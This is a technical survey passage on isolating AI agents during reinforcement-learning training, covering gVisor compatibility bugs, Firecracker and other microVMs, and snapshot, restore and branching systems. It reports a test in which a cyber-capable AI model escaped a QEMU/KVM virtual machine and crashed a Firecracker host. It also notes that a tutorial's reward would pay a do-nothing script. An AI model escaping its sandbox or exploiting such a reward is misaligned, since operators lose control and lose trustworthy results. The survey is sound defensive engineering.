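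After the fixes, gVisor was 0.13 points ahead of runc, a net difference of fewer than 100 tasks. This lead is noise, because an imitation of Linux cannot be more correct than Linux. About 13% of the tasks failed even under runc, many because of unreliable tests or broken build environments, and one test in the Jekyll website builder failed about a third of the time in any environment. Differences between the datasets also partly cancel in the total. For example, gVisor passed about 94 more SWE-rebench tasks than runc but about 65 fewer from Multi-SWE-RL. Tan and colleagues retried tasks in the main datasets but published only pass rates, so chance passes on other tasks could hide some failures specific to gVisor.

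gVisor remained behind on three datasets. On SWE-smith the gap is 0.06 points, about 23 tasks out of 38,513. On Multi-SWE-RL it is 0.92 points, but Tencent was still adapting its evaluation software to that dataset, and nearly three-quarters of the tasks failed under both runtimes. A task that always fails cannot reveal a gVisor bug, so this is the weakest of the ten comparisons. Terminal-Bench 2 has a gap of only two tasks, but they are two out of 89, in a dataset built around the kind of terminal work that agents do all day.

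### A wrong detail and an old race

Tencent's engineers found one of the worst bugs when a CPU graph showed unusually high use on their evaluation cluster. They traced it to tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open. In each agent's container, the tmux server used 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and almost nothing under runc.

tmux uses a system call named poll to wait for activity on its open connections. For each connection, the program fills in one field with the events it wants to hear about, and the kernel reports what happened in a second field. Linux never changes the first field. gVisor added two flags to it, for errors and closed connections, and wrote the whole record back. This confused libevent, the library that tmux uses to manage its connections, and it failed to remove the ones that had closed. Every later poll then returned at once to report an invalid connection,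 and tmux called it again in an endless loop.

The fix was to write back only the second field, and tmux's processor use fell to zero. Other programs that use libevent in the same way benefit too. This kind of bug could easily leave a pass rate unchanged, because the terminal still works, but it would waste a lot of processor time on machines as densely packed as DeepSeek's.

gVisor turned out not to be at fault in a second case, which involved the Android version of the Thunderbird email program. Its build tool, Gradle, received a single command to delete old build files and run the tests, using eight parallel workers. Under gVisor the command often stopped with a message that it could not delete a directory. The engineers then ran the same command seven times under runc, and it failed five times.

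The cause was a race inside the build, in which one part of the project was still writing files into a directory while another part was trying to delete it. gVisor's slower system calls left more time for the two to collide, which made the failure more likely, though seven runs are too few to tell by how much. Splitting the command in two, so that Gradle finished deleting before it started testing, solved the problem.

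Other failures came from features that gVisor lacked. The file-synchronization program Syncthing failed 16 tests because the Sentry did not implement a system call for copying part of a file. Another Syncthing test waited for a notification that Linux sends when a program empties a file, but gVisor did not send it. Tencent's engineers added both features.

### Why Tencent chose gVisor, and where it falls short

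Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor to microVMs mainly because it runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, without the special hardware access that microVMs need. They also call it cheaper and more flexible, with less startup and resource overhead. It works with their existing Docker and Kubernetes systems, and they have no guest kernels to maintain. They add that it is easier to use with GPUs, although their tests covered only CPU work.

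The engineers give no cost or startup figures, and outside evidence is mixed. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Sentry can notify the host directly when a sandbox frees memory, which suits agents whose memory use rises and falls sharply. But when *Nanvix* replayed a record of real cloud requests on one server, starting a new sandbox for each, gVisor sustained 8.6 requests per second and Firecracker sustained 43. The requests were tiny web jobs, far shorter than a training rollout, but the result is a reason to test gVisor's startup under load before relying on it for large bursts.

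Amazon's training service did not adopt gVisor. Yan and colleagues block outbound traffic with packet-filter rules inside each sandbox, and gVisor only partly supports that filter. They have not measured what they would lose by switching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov add that gVisor blocks io_uring, a newer Linux interface for fast file and network operations, and ignores any AppArmor profile that an operator assigns to a container. The Sentry implements only widely used features, so a task that loads code into the kernel or depends on unusual hardware needs a virtual machine.

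### Google's training example

Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* is a tutorial on connecting gVisor sandboxes to a small reinforcement learning loop on GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service. The loop trains the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on a single SWE-bench issue from the web framework Django. A pool keeps ten gVisor sandboxes ready, each with 2 CPUs, 4 gigabytes of memory and a copy of the Django repository.

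At each training step, the model reads the issue and the file with the bug, then writes four alternative shell scripts to fix the bug. Ray, a framework for distributing Python work, handles the four scripts in parallel. For each script, a worker requests a sandbox from the pool, runs the script for up to 60 seconds and deletes the sandbox. Google says it takes under 200 milliseconds to obtain a sandbox, because the containers are already running. GRPO then uses the four rewards to update the model.

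A network rule stops the scripts from contacting the cloud's metadata server, which could give them the machine's access tokens. The scripts can still reach the rest of the internet, including the public repository that contains the real fix.

The tutorial also simplifies the task. The model writes its script in a single attempt and never sees the output, so there is no agent loop. The reward is 1 if the script finishes without an error, 0.1 if it fails, and 0 if the model's answer contains no script. The code never runs Django's tests, so a script that does nothing would get a reward of 1. To train a useful model this way, a developer would first have to replace that reward with a real grader.

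## MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs a real Linux kernel for one sandbox. Using a real kernel avoids the compatibility bugs that Tencent had to fix in gVisor, which imitates Linux. The processor also helps isolate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. But each sandbox has to boot an operating system and keep it in memory, and the host has to support virtualization.

### Hardware virtualization

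Modern processors have a guest mode, in which a kernel keeps its usual control over its own programs but has no direct control over the physical machine. The processor translates each memory address twice. The guest kernel's tables convert a program's address into a location in what the guest treats as physical memory. A second set of tables, which only the host can change, converts that into a location in real memory. A guest cannot read another guest's memory because the host's tables do not map any of its addresses to that memory.

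Calculations in the guest run at close to full speed, and the guest's kernel handles system calls without involving the host. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a block of data from its disk, the processor pauses it and returns control to the host. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM handles some of these interruptions and passes the rest to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that imitates the guest's hardware.

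QEMU, the traditional monitor, can imitate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB ports. An attacker who controls a guest can send malformed requests to any device attached to it, so every unnecessary device is another possible way to escape. QEMU has over 1.4 million lines of code, according to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon wrote to replace QEMU, had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It still relies on KVM, which added 120,000 lines to the host kernel.

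### How Firecracker starts a guest

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short functions, and released the code in 2018. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. Before the guest boots, a helper program called the jailer confines that process with the same tools used for containers. It hides all but a few of the host's files from the process, puts it in its own namespaces, drops its privileges and installs a seccomp filter. The filter allowed 24 system calls in 2020, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov more recently counted 55.

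The operator's software then specifies the kernel, disk, number of processor cores and amount of memory for Firecracker to use. Firecracker loads the kernel straight into the guest's memory, skipping the BIOS and boot loader that a physical computer would need. The kernel starts, finds its devices, mounts the disk and runs its first program. In an agent's sandbox, that program usually starts a small service that receives the agent's commands.

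The 2020 version of Firecracker provided a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. Current deployments use a few more devices. *DSec*, DeepSeek's platform, adds two that help save memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents under strict network rules, relies on vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. Its designers chose Firecracker partly because vsock lets the host offer the guest only selected channels.

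The host has little to do for a guest. When a guest program saves a file, the guest kernel uses its own file-system code to decide which disk blocks to change, then places a request in memory shared with Firecracker, which writes those blocks to a disk file on the host. Agache and colleagues chose this design over letting guests open the host's folders directly, which would have exposed the host's large and complex file-system code to them.

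An attacker with root access in the guest still has to find a flaw in Firecracker or KVM to escape the VM. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is confined to the jail and needs another flaw to leave it. A flaw in KVM could be more serious because KVM is part of the host kernel, outside the jail.

### Boot times and memory since 2020

Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start application code in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, and could create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. These figures come from Amazon's own engineers and depend on a stripped-down guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Adding a network card increased startup time by about 20 milliseconds.

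Even a boot time of 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda, where a customer may be waiting, so Amazon kept a few booted microVMs in reserve. The average number needed is the creation rate multiplied by the boot time, so at eight new microVMs per second it is 8 × 0.125, or one.

Among more recent sources, *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor*, a page from Northflank, which sells microVM sandboxes, still gives 125 milliseconds and 5 megabytes, while *Tracekit Box* puts boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. In the replay of cloud requests described earlier, *Nanvix* measured 43 requests per second on one server with a new Firecracker microVM for each request, well below the earlier figure of 150. The replay counted completed requests on a different machine, so it doesn't show that Firecracker has become slower, but it is a more useful guide to performance under load.

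Boot time is also only part of the wait. Yan and colleagues report that creating a single ordinary container in Amazon's training service took a median of 2.2 seconds, even without its network guards. If a microVM needs the same cluster services, an extra tenth of a second to boot its kernel will hardly matter.

The 5-megabyte figure covers only the monitor. At DSec's density of 800 microVMs per machine, the monitors would need about 4 gigabytes of memory, and the machines average roughly 1.5 terabytes. The guests use far more memory than the monitors because each has its own kernel and may keep its own copies of files that the host has already cached.

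*Nanvix* avoids most of this startup time by giving each program a tiny kernel that boots in one or two milliseconds. The kernel forwards file and network requests to a second virtual machine, which a customer's programs share. The fast boot suggests that most of a microVM's startup time comes from booting Linux rather than from virtualization itself. But programs have to be recompiled for Nanvix, so it would not suit agents that download and run ordinary Linux software.

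Disk and network speed were weaker points in 2020. A Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small random reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time. Network throughput was about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both. An operator whose agents compile large projects should time those builds on the current version, since boot times don't show how much slow disk or network access will delay them.

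### Kata Containers, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun

Firecracker runs virtual machines but doesn't manage container images or assign jobs to servers. Kata Containers lets ordinary container software use such virtual machines. Kubernetes requests a container as usual, and Kata starts a small virtual machine and runs the container inside it, so a team can keep its existing images and much of its cluster software.

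Kata needs a separate monitor, and the operator can choose which one. It originally used QEMU and can also use Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. A customer who knows only that a sandbox uses Kata therefore can't tell how many devices the guest can reach.

Cloud Hypervisor shares much of its code with Firecracker, but it can also run Windows guests, use Microsoft's hypervisor instead of KVM, and give a guest direct access to a physical device such as a GPU. In the 2020 tests, its memory overhead was about 13 megabytes per virtual machine, compared with 3 for Firecracker and 131 for QEMU, and it booted slightly faster than Firecracker. Northflank uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor for most of its microVM sandboxes, and Firecracker or gVisor for some workloads.

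libkrun is a library that lets another program start a microVM without running a separate monitor. It works on both Linux and macOS, which makes it useful for tools on developers' computers. It can share host folders with the guest and pass the guest's network connections through the host program. That program then has to be confined too, because libkrun's security model treats the guest and the monitor as equally trusted.

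### Root access and Docker inside the guest

Each microVM has its own kernel, so an operator can give the agent real root access. The agent can change kernel settings, mount disks and create network devices, and the effects normally stay inside the guest. A kernel crash ends only one rollout. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, which has to block dangerous operations even when the agent is root.

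Root access also lets an agent do coding tasks that need Docker. An agent repairing a web application, for example, may have to start a database in a container before it can run the tests. *MicroVMs vs. containers for running AI-generated code*, a guide from Vercel, which sells microVM sandboxes, recommends running Docker inside the agent's own microVM. The agent then controls only the containers in that microVM, and the operator doesn't have to expose the host's Docker connection.

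The containers inside the guest still share its kernel, so an escape from the database container could reach the agent's files. Vercel suggests using separate microVMs where this matters. This risk usually doesn't matter for a single repair task, because the repository and the database belong to the same job.

Running Docker inside a microVM can require extra setup. DSec builds the guest's file system by stacking several read-only layers under a writable one, and Docker's usual storage system cannot stack its own layers on top of that file system. Huang and colleagues solve this by attaching a separate writable disk for Docker's data.

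Hosted agent services often put more than the agent's commands in the microVM. *Tide* (2026) describes platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B, that keep the harness, project files and tools in one microVM while the model runs elsewhere. Each microVM has its own kernel, which separates one customer from another but doesn't protect the harness from a malicious package that the agent installs in the same microVM.

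### Physical servers and nested virtualization

A microVM needs the processor's virtualization features. An operator with physical servers can use them directly, but a cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine. Running a microVM there requires nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. The cloud provider has to allow this, and some interruptions take longer because the provider's virtualization software handles them first.

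Amazon runs Lambda's microVMs on physical servers, and DeepSeek does the same for DSec. Huang and colleagues also avoided nested virtualization in their experiments. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it wanted to keep using ordinary cloud machines.

Even with a private kernel, a guest can sometimes infer another guest's data from small timing differences when both use the same processor core or cached file. For public services, Agache and colleagues recommend disabling hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a core, and avoiding shared files and merged memory between guests. These precautions reduce the number of sandboxes a server can hold.

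DeepSeek keeps hyper-threading on and lets microVMs share cached copies of read-only files. This saves hardware but weakens the separation between microVMs. That risk is easier to accept when every microVM belongs to the same company than in a public service, where customers expect stronger separation.

### What three training operators chose

DeepSeek uses Firecracker microVMs mainly for security and computer-use tasks, and ordinary containers for most software repair. Those containers run inside QEMU virtual machines, which help protect the physical server, but an agent that escapes from its container can still attack other containers in the same virtual machine.

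Running containers inside virtual machines makes it hard to choose the right size for the virtual machines. Lambda originally gave each customer one or more virtual machines and ran each function in a container inside them. Agache and colleagues found it hard to fill fixed-size virtual machines efficiently, which was one reason for building Firecracker. An operator can enlarge a virtual machine when it fills up, but *Nanvix* measured a delay of more than 80 milliseconds when adding a processor or memory.

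DeepSeek can use much larger virtual machines because it doesn't need one for each outside customer. In its test cluster, a virtual machine for containers had 192 hardware threads and 512 gigabytes of memory. One oversized or idle container wastes only a small share of that capacity.

When training *InfiX-V1*, a language model with 209 billion parameters, InfiX AI and its partners ran every agent task in its own microVM. They combined Harbor, which organizes tasks and runs many rollouts in parallel, with E2B, which uses Firecracker to run the sandboxes. The system adds and removes sandboxes as demand changes. It can also pause an unfinished rollout and the task's clock while the model is updated, so the agent doesn't lose time.

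The sandboxes and the GPUs are on separate networks. A service called the Rollout Hub passes requests between them, forwarding each request only once it has fully arrived. In stress tests with large requests, this reduced the delivery failure rate to zero. The total of more than 100,000 sandboxes shows that a training project can use microVMs for every task. However, InfiX AI reports neither peak concurrency nor a comparison with containers, so the extra overhead of microVMs remains unclear.

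Amazon's *Sandman* stayed with runc, partly to avoid nested virtualization or a move to physical servers. The paper reports that, besides sharing a kernel and allowing root access, its containers have no seccomp profile, user namespace or read-only file system. Without a seccomp filter, agents can make more kinds of system call than Docker's defaults would allow.

*Sandman*'s servers are normally virtual machines, so an agent that escaped its container would still be inside a virtual machine, as it would in DSec. The virtual machine would be a further barrier protecting the cloud provider's hardware, but it wouldn't protect other containers on the server, including those of unrelated teams.

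### SideKernel on macOS

Firecracker doesn't run directly on macOS because it depends on KVM. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents built on Apple's virtualization software. The sandbox uses a Linux kernel from the Kata project and a set of Ubuntu files. When the user types a command in a project folder, SideKernel starts a new microVM with access to that folder.

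The agent can install packages and change its own system without touching the rest of the Mac. It has to ask the user before opening a file outside the project. Claude's login details normally stay on the Mac, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests. SideKernel shares the project folder with the guest directly, which Firecracker's designers chose not to allow. This is convenient for a developer who edits the same files on the Mac, but the agent can delete or damage those files.

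Prasakis first surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers and security workers. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 had never tried one, including 21 who had never considered it. The most common difficulties for current and former users were networking and setting up their tools again, followed by sharing files. The survey was informal and drew heavily on Prasakis's own contacts, who probably think about security more than most developers do.

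Prasakis then tested whether SideKernel and four other microVM tools had built-in features that addressed these difficulties.

| Sandbox | File sharing, of 9 tests | Networking, of 5 tests | Setup, of 9 tests | Total, of 23 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

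SideKernel lost points on networking because it can block almost all internet access but cannot allow only a chosen list of sites. The developer designed and ran the tests, and each feature counted equally. The scores are useful for choosing a convenient tool, but they don't measure security, speed or memory use. SideKernel has had no formal security review. It cannot run native Mac programs, so anyone building a Mac app would still need to test it outside the sandbox.

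### Whether a virtual machine is enough

In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that a cyber-capable AI model could escape a standard QEMU/KVM virtual machine. A separate kernel is therefore not enough on its own to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The finding also matters for DSec's containers, whose second barrier uses QEMU and KVM, although an agent would have to escape its container first.

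Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends using monitors like Firecracker, which have few devices, and installing security fixes promptly. Fewer devices mean less code in which an attacker could find a flaw. Even a minimal monitor depends on the host's kernel, though, and a published fix can reveal a flaw that attackers then exploit on unpatched systems. The company also advises operators to limit how long agents can run, watch them closely and give each job a clean environment.

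Agache and colleagues give another reason to expect a smaller monitor to be safer. They cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in heavily used code, and in their experience monitors mostly rely on that code. But the research counted only bugs that people had already found. Capable models may find others, so the percentage is weak evidence of how well Firecracker would contain them.

Trail of Bits tested its model against Firecracker. The model failed to escape in the time allowed, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. On one of DeepSeek's busiest machines, a crash like that could interrupt 800 rollouts.

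This was a single trial with one model on a host that was not fully patched. It does not show whether an up-to-date host would stay running, or whether Firecracker would still contain the model after more time or repeated attempts. Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun would need their own tests because they expose different code. Firecracker would also need testing with the extra devices that training platforms add, since the case for a minimal microVM depends on how little the guest can reach.

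## Saving, restoring and copying a running sandbox

A host crash ends every rollout on the machine unless the operator has saved the sandboxes elsewhere. A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox that an operator can restore later. Operators also use snapshots to start many sandboxes from one prepared state, to return to an earlier point in a task, and to free memory when a training job stops.

### Disk snapshots and full snapshots

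A disk snapshot saves only files, so it preserves the agent's edits and installed packages but no running programs. If the agent had started a database or loaded a dataset into a Python session, it has to do so again after a restore. A full snapshot also saves the sandbox's memory and the state of its processors and devices, so every program continues from the instruction it had reached.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed three large Python libraries that were already on disk. Importing one took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even with Python's compiled files ready, but restoring a full snapshot made after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

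The saved files and memory have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that some coding agents undo their work by resetting the repository with Git, but this doesn't reset running programs. A program may then keep working with file contents that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the memory returns programs to an earlier state but leaves the newer files on disk.

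Pausing the sandbox first avoids this problem. The software company Cortex describes in *sandboxing agents part 2* how it saves a Firecracker microVM. It pauses the guest, has Firecracker write the processor and device state to one file and the memory to another, copies the disk separately, and stores the three parts as a single snapshot. *Themis* (2026), a tool that tests file systems by repeatedly copying a virtual machine, also waits until no disk request is in progress. Otherwise the saved memory might list a write as unfinished when the saved disk already contained it.

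Without a virtual machine around the sandbox, a tool has to save the processes one by one. CRIU, a widely used Linux program, records each process's memory and open files and can rebuild the process from that record. Waypoint, a tool from Columbia University's DAPLab, combines process checkpoints with a record of file changes and a terminal session that stays open. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) reports that Waypoint's developers had underestimated how much the terminal mattered.

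### How a microVM resumes

To restore a microVM, the host starts a new Firecracker process, which recreates the virtual devices and loads the saved processor state. Firecracker can map the memory file instead of reading all of it. Mapping tells the host kernel where in the file to find each part of the guest's memory, and takes very little time even for a large file. The virtual processors then start, and the guest continues where it stopped.

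The host loads memory in pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. When the guest accesses a page that isn't loaded yet, the processor interrupts it, the host reads the page from the file, and the guest continues. Several guests can read the same loaded page. If one tries to change it, the host first makes a private copy for that guest. This is called copy-on-write, and it leaves the snapshot unchanged.

If 50 sandboxes start from a snapshot with 2 gigabytes of memory and each changes 200 megabytes of it, together they need at most about 12 gigabytes, compared with 100 gigabytes for 50 complete copies. The shared pages take up 2 of those 12 gigabytes and the private pages take up the other 10.

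The method works only if the host catches every write, and *Themis* describes one way it can miss some. Processors cache recent address translations, including whether a program may write to a page. If the host doesn't clear the cached translations when it makes a copy, a guest can keep writing to pages that should now be read-only, and its changes end up in the shared original. Clearing them once per copy fixes this.

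Because most memory pages load later, the first commands can be slow even when the restore time is short. Dong and colleagues ran their own installation of E2B, the Firecracker-based sandbox platform, and measured an average restore of 425 milliseconds. About 61% of that, or 260 milliseconds, was spent waiting for the agent's process to respond after the virtual machine had resumed, so a timer that stopped when the virtual machine resumed would have missed it.

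The delay can be much longer if the snapshot is on another machine. *SnapShare* (2026), a system for short cloud functions, uses remote storage that takes milliseconds to return each piece of data. If an agent's first test run touched 2,000 missing pages, and the host fetched them one at a time in 1 millisecond each, the run would take 2 seconds longer, even if the restore itself took only 50 milliseconds. *SnapShare* reduces this delay by loading in advance the function's working set, the pages it is likely to need. A coding agent's next command is harder to predict, so operators comparing sandbox services should time the first real command, such as a test run, as well as the restore.

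### When one sandbox becomes many

Each copy starts with its random-number generators in the same state, so two copies can produce identical passwords or encryption keys. Rollouts started from one snapshot would still differ, because the model's actions are sampled outside the sandbox, but randomized tests might use the same inputs in every copy.

On Hacker News, a developer of a tool for copying virtual machines acknowledged this problem and described the remedy given in Firecracker's documentation. After each copy, the operator gives the guest kernel fresh random data and makes it reseed its generator. Software with its own generator, such as the Python library NumPy, must be reseeded separately. Newer Linux kernels can reseed themselves when the virtual machine monitor signals that it has restored them, but this doesn't reset generators inside programs.

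Copies also share a memory layout. Linux normally loads programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, but an attacker who learns the addresses in one copy knows them in all the others. Another Hacker News commenter suggested keeping snapshots private and replacing them regularly. Replacing them limits how long a leaked layout is useful, but copies made from the same snapshot still share a layout until their programs restart.

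Duplicate network addresses and credentials cause more immediate trouble. Two sandboxes with the same address on one network can receive each other's traffic, and a server may treat two sandboxes with the same login token as one client. The open-source tool forkd has an option to put each copy in its own network namespace, which prevents the address conflict. Operators can avoid duplicate tokens by leaving them out of the snapshot and issuing a new one to each copy after the restore.

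A restored guest's clock may also continue from the time of the snapshot. If the snapshot is a week old, the guest may reject a website's new security certificate because the certificate's start date is later than the guest's current time. Build tools that compare file times may repeat work or skip it. The service that receives the agent's commands should correct the clock before running the first one. Even then, the sudden jump in time may cause programs to treat their pending requests as overdue.

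Network connections rarely survive restoring or copying. The server at the other end may have closed the connection in the meantime, and several copies cannot share one connection. It is safest for programs to close their connections before the snapshot and reconnect afterward. Restoring a sandbox cannot undo anything it did elsewhere, such as changing a remote database.

### Readie: a small library of prepared starts

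The simplest use of a snapshot is to start every sandbox from the same prepared state. For agents that analyze data in Python, it is hard to decide which libraries to load before taking the snapshot. A snapshot containing all the common ones is slow to restore, while a separate snapshot for every combination takes too much storage. The agent's needs can also change during a task. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

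Their system, Readie, keeps a small set of full snapshots with different libraries loaded. When a script arrives, Readie estimates how long each snapshot would take:

start-up time = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of snapshot + time to import any missing packages

It then restores the snapshot with the lowest estimate into a new gVisor container and imports whatever is missing. Sivaraman and colleagues obtained the two constants by timing 50 snapshots of different sizes.

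The formula shows when a library is worth including in a snapshot. A library that occupies 100 megabytes adds 0.31 seconds to every restore. If importing it takes 2 seconds, including it saves time overall only if at least about one in six scripts using that snapshot needs it. Readie makes this kind of calculation across 15,299 example scripts. It repeatedly adds the snapshot that would save the most time until it runs out of storage or more snapshots no longer help. With 10 gigabytes of storage, it chose 33 snapshots.

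The researchers compared Readie with three other methods, limiting each to 15 gigabytes of storage. They used one set of scripts similar to the examples and another that a different agent had written without seeing the examples.

| Method | Start-up, 1,535 similar scripts | Start-up and execution, same scripts | Start-up, 832 unfamiliar scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages for each script | 7.31 hours | 9.85 hours | 4.59 hours |
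| One large image with common packages | 2.07 hours | 4.73 hours | 1.40 hours |
| A snapshot for each combination of packages | 0.98 hours | 3.88 hours | 0.87 hours |
| Readie | 0.33 hours | 2.96 hours | 0.43 hours |

Readie cut start-up time on the similar scripts by factors of 22, 6.3 and 3. The factor of 22 compares Readie with downloading and installing packages for every script, so a platform that already keeps them on disk should gain less. Separate snapshots for each combination were slower mainly because they occupied 279 gigabytes and only 8 fit on the machine, so the system had to fetch most of them over the network. When the machine had room for all of them, they matched Readie's speed but used 14 times as much storage.

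Average start-up time rose from 0.77 seconds for the similar scripts to 1.86 seconds for unfamiliar ones. The slowest 5% of unfamiliar scripts took more than 7 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for the similar scripts.

Sivaraman and colleagues also replayed an agent's code from 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Readie reduced total start-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14 hours and overall running time from 4.40 hours to 3.35 hours. Tasks with short scripts benefited most.

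Some packages change how others behave as soon as a program imports them. A script could produce a different result because its snapshot contained a package the script doesn't import. The researchers suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots. Software-repair tasks will probably benefit less from snapshots, since each task depends on its own repository and fewer tasks can share a snapshot.

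### Branching from the middle of a task

Snapshots also let an agent try several approaches from the same point. In DAPLab's example, Waypoint runs a script that prepares some data, saves a snapshot, tries one fix, then restores the snapshot and tries another. Some reinforcement learning methods branch in the same way, so several rollouts share their early steps.

Dong and colleagues measured the alternative, repeating the earlier work for every branch. They used recorded attempts at SWE-bench tasks in which the agent searched through possible fixes and often returned to an earlier state. Rebuilding a state took an average of 14.2 seconds. Running the agent's earlier commands again took 51% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took 4%.

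At that rate, preparing eight branches takes 8 × 14.2, or about 114 seconds. With E2B, saving the prepared state takes 1.07 seconds and restoring each copy takes about 0.42 seconds, for a total of 4.5 seconds. The table shows the totals for a whole search, which averaged 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores, assuming the operations run one after another.

| Method | Eight branches from one state | One complete search |
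|---|---|---|
| Repeat the earlier work | 114 seconds | 395 seconds |
| Save and restore the whole virtual machine with E2B | 4.5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Save and restore only changes with DeltaBox | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

For eight branches, copying the virtual machine already removes 96% of the work. If an agent spent 10 minutes compiling a large project to prepare the task, repeating that for each branch would take 80 minutes of machine time, while preparing it once and copying the virtual machine would take just over 10. DeltaBox's extra speed matters most when an agent saves and restores at nearly every step.

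DeltaBox is fast because little changes between steps. Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files by size. DeltaBox saves the files by making the current writable layer read-only and putting an empty layer on top for later changes. It restores them by switching back to the earlier set of layers. Linux's standard layered file system cannot do this while programs have files open, so the researchers modified it.

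For memory, DeltaBox uses fork, the system call that a Linux process uses to copy itself. The two processes share memory until one changes it. DeltaBox freezes the copy and keeps it as a template. To return to that point, it stops the current process and forks the template. It also saves a CRIU copy to disk in the background, in case it later deletes the template to free memory.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a sandbox, which it does while the agent waits for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds from a template or 9.29 from the CRIU copy. In replays of 12 searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time spent on model responses and commands, while E2B added 64–86%. In a test that made up to 64 copies of a process with 64 megabytes of memory, DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times as fast as E2B and CubeSandbox, another platform that copies whole virtual machines.

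DeltaBox does better in this comparison partly because it copies less. Its branches run as processes inside one microVM and share a kernel, so a kernel crash ends all of them. E2B normally gives each branch its own virtual machine. DeltaBox's branches also share files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox doesn't restore those files. A branch that changed a system setting could affect the others and make their rewards misleading. Training on independent attempts would need either a separate microVM for each attempt or a wider set of protected files.

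Fork copies only the thread that calls it, so DeltaBox has to use CRIU instead of templates when the agent has other threads or child processes running. An agent that leaves a web server running between commands, for example, could not use templates, the fastest method. Network connections cause a similar problem, so DeltaBox keeps the agent's connections to the model in a separate process that it neither saves nor copies.

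Templates also use memory. When Dong and colleagues kept all of them, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit this by deleting templates that the search no longer needs and by skipping checkpoints after commands that only read files. In one test, such commands accounted for 77% of checkpoints. Returning to a skipped point means running those commands again, so the researchers recommend skipping checkpoints only when memory is scarce.

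### Pausing while training is interrupted

DeepSeek's GPU cluster regularly stops training jobs to make room for others. The harness used to run inside the training job, so an interruption ended the agent loop but left its sandbox running on DSec. To recover, the system went through a log of earlier commands and returned their recorded results instead of running them again, since some would have had a different effect the second time.

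With its V4.1 model, DeepSeek also moved the harness onto DSec. The harness now runs in the sandbox with the agent's tools, and a separate container manages the rollout. When the GPU job returns, it reconnects to both and continues.

The waiting sandboxes would still occupy memory, so the training system has DSec pause them. Huang and colleagues describe different methods for containers and microVMs. For a container, DSec freezes the processes, then makes the kernel move their memory to disk and drop cached files. To resume the container, it starts loading the memory back and unfreezes the processes. For a microVM, DSec saves a full snapshot and ends the Firecracker process, then resumes the microVM by starting a new process from the snapshot. In both cases, sending a command to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

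A frozen container still depends on the kernel it was running on, so a reboot would destroy it. A microVM snapshot can survive a reboot if its files do. Huang and colleagues did not measure how long either method takes or how much memory it frees.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese AI company, routinely paused sandboxes while training its Kimi K3 model. Each training round stopped generating rollouts once a set share had finished, and the unfinished ones continued in the next round. Their sandboxes ran on AgentENV, a Firecracker-based system that Moonshot developed with partners. According to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's technical report gives 133 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 49 to resume it. The project's own description, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, gives under 100 milliseconds to pause and under 50 to resume. Neither account gives the time until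 the first command finishes after a resume, so page loading could add to these figures.

AgentENV is fast partly because it saves only changes. To save the disk, it seals the current writable layer and adds an empty one, much as DeltaBox does. Sealing takes longer after many writes because the system has to finish pending writes and build an index. To save memory, a modified version of Firecracker lists the pages that have changed since the last checkpoint. AgentENV reads those pages directly from the virtual machine's memory and saves them as another layer. Sandboxes that resume from the same snapshot on one machine share a single read-only copy of its memory.

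A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory, but its snapshot takes up storage. Saving and resuming together take less than 0.2 seconds, which could make it practical to pause even while the model writes a long response. Park and colleagues estimated that this would cost more than leaving the sandbox on, but they used the prices of a hosted service. A company with its own machines would instead have to weigh the memory freed by pausing against the extra disk traffic.

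Moonshot also copied finished sandboxes for grading, so that the tests could not alter the originals. However, the copy includes any programs the agent left running and any tools it changed, which could affect the grade. Amazon's method of applying the patch in a fresh sandbox protects the score better. Copying is more useful when the result is a running service or a configured system that a patch cannot capture.

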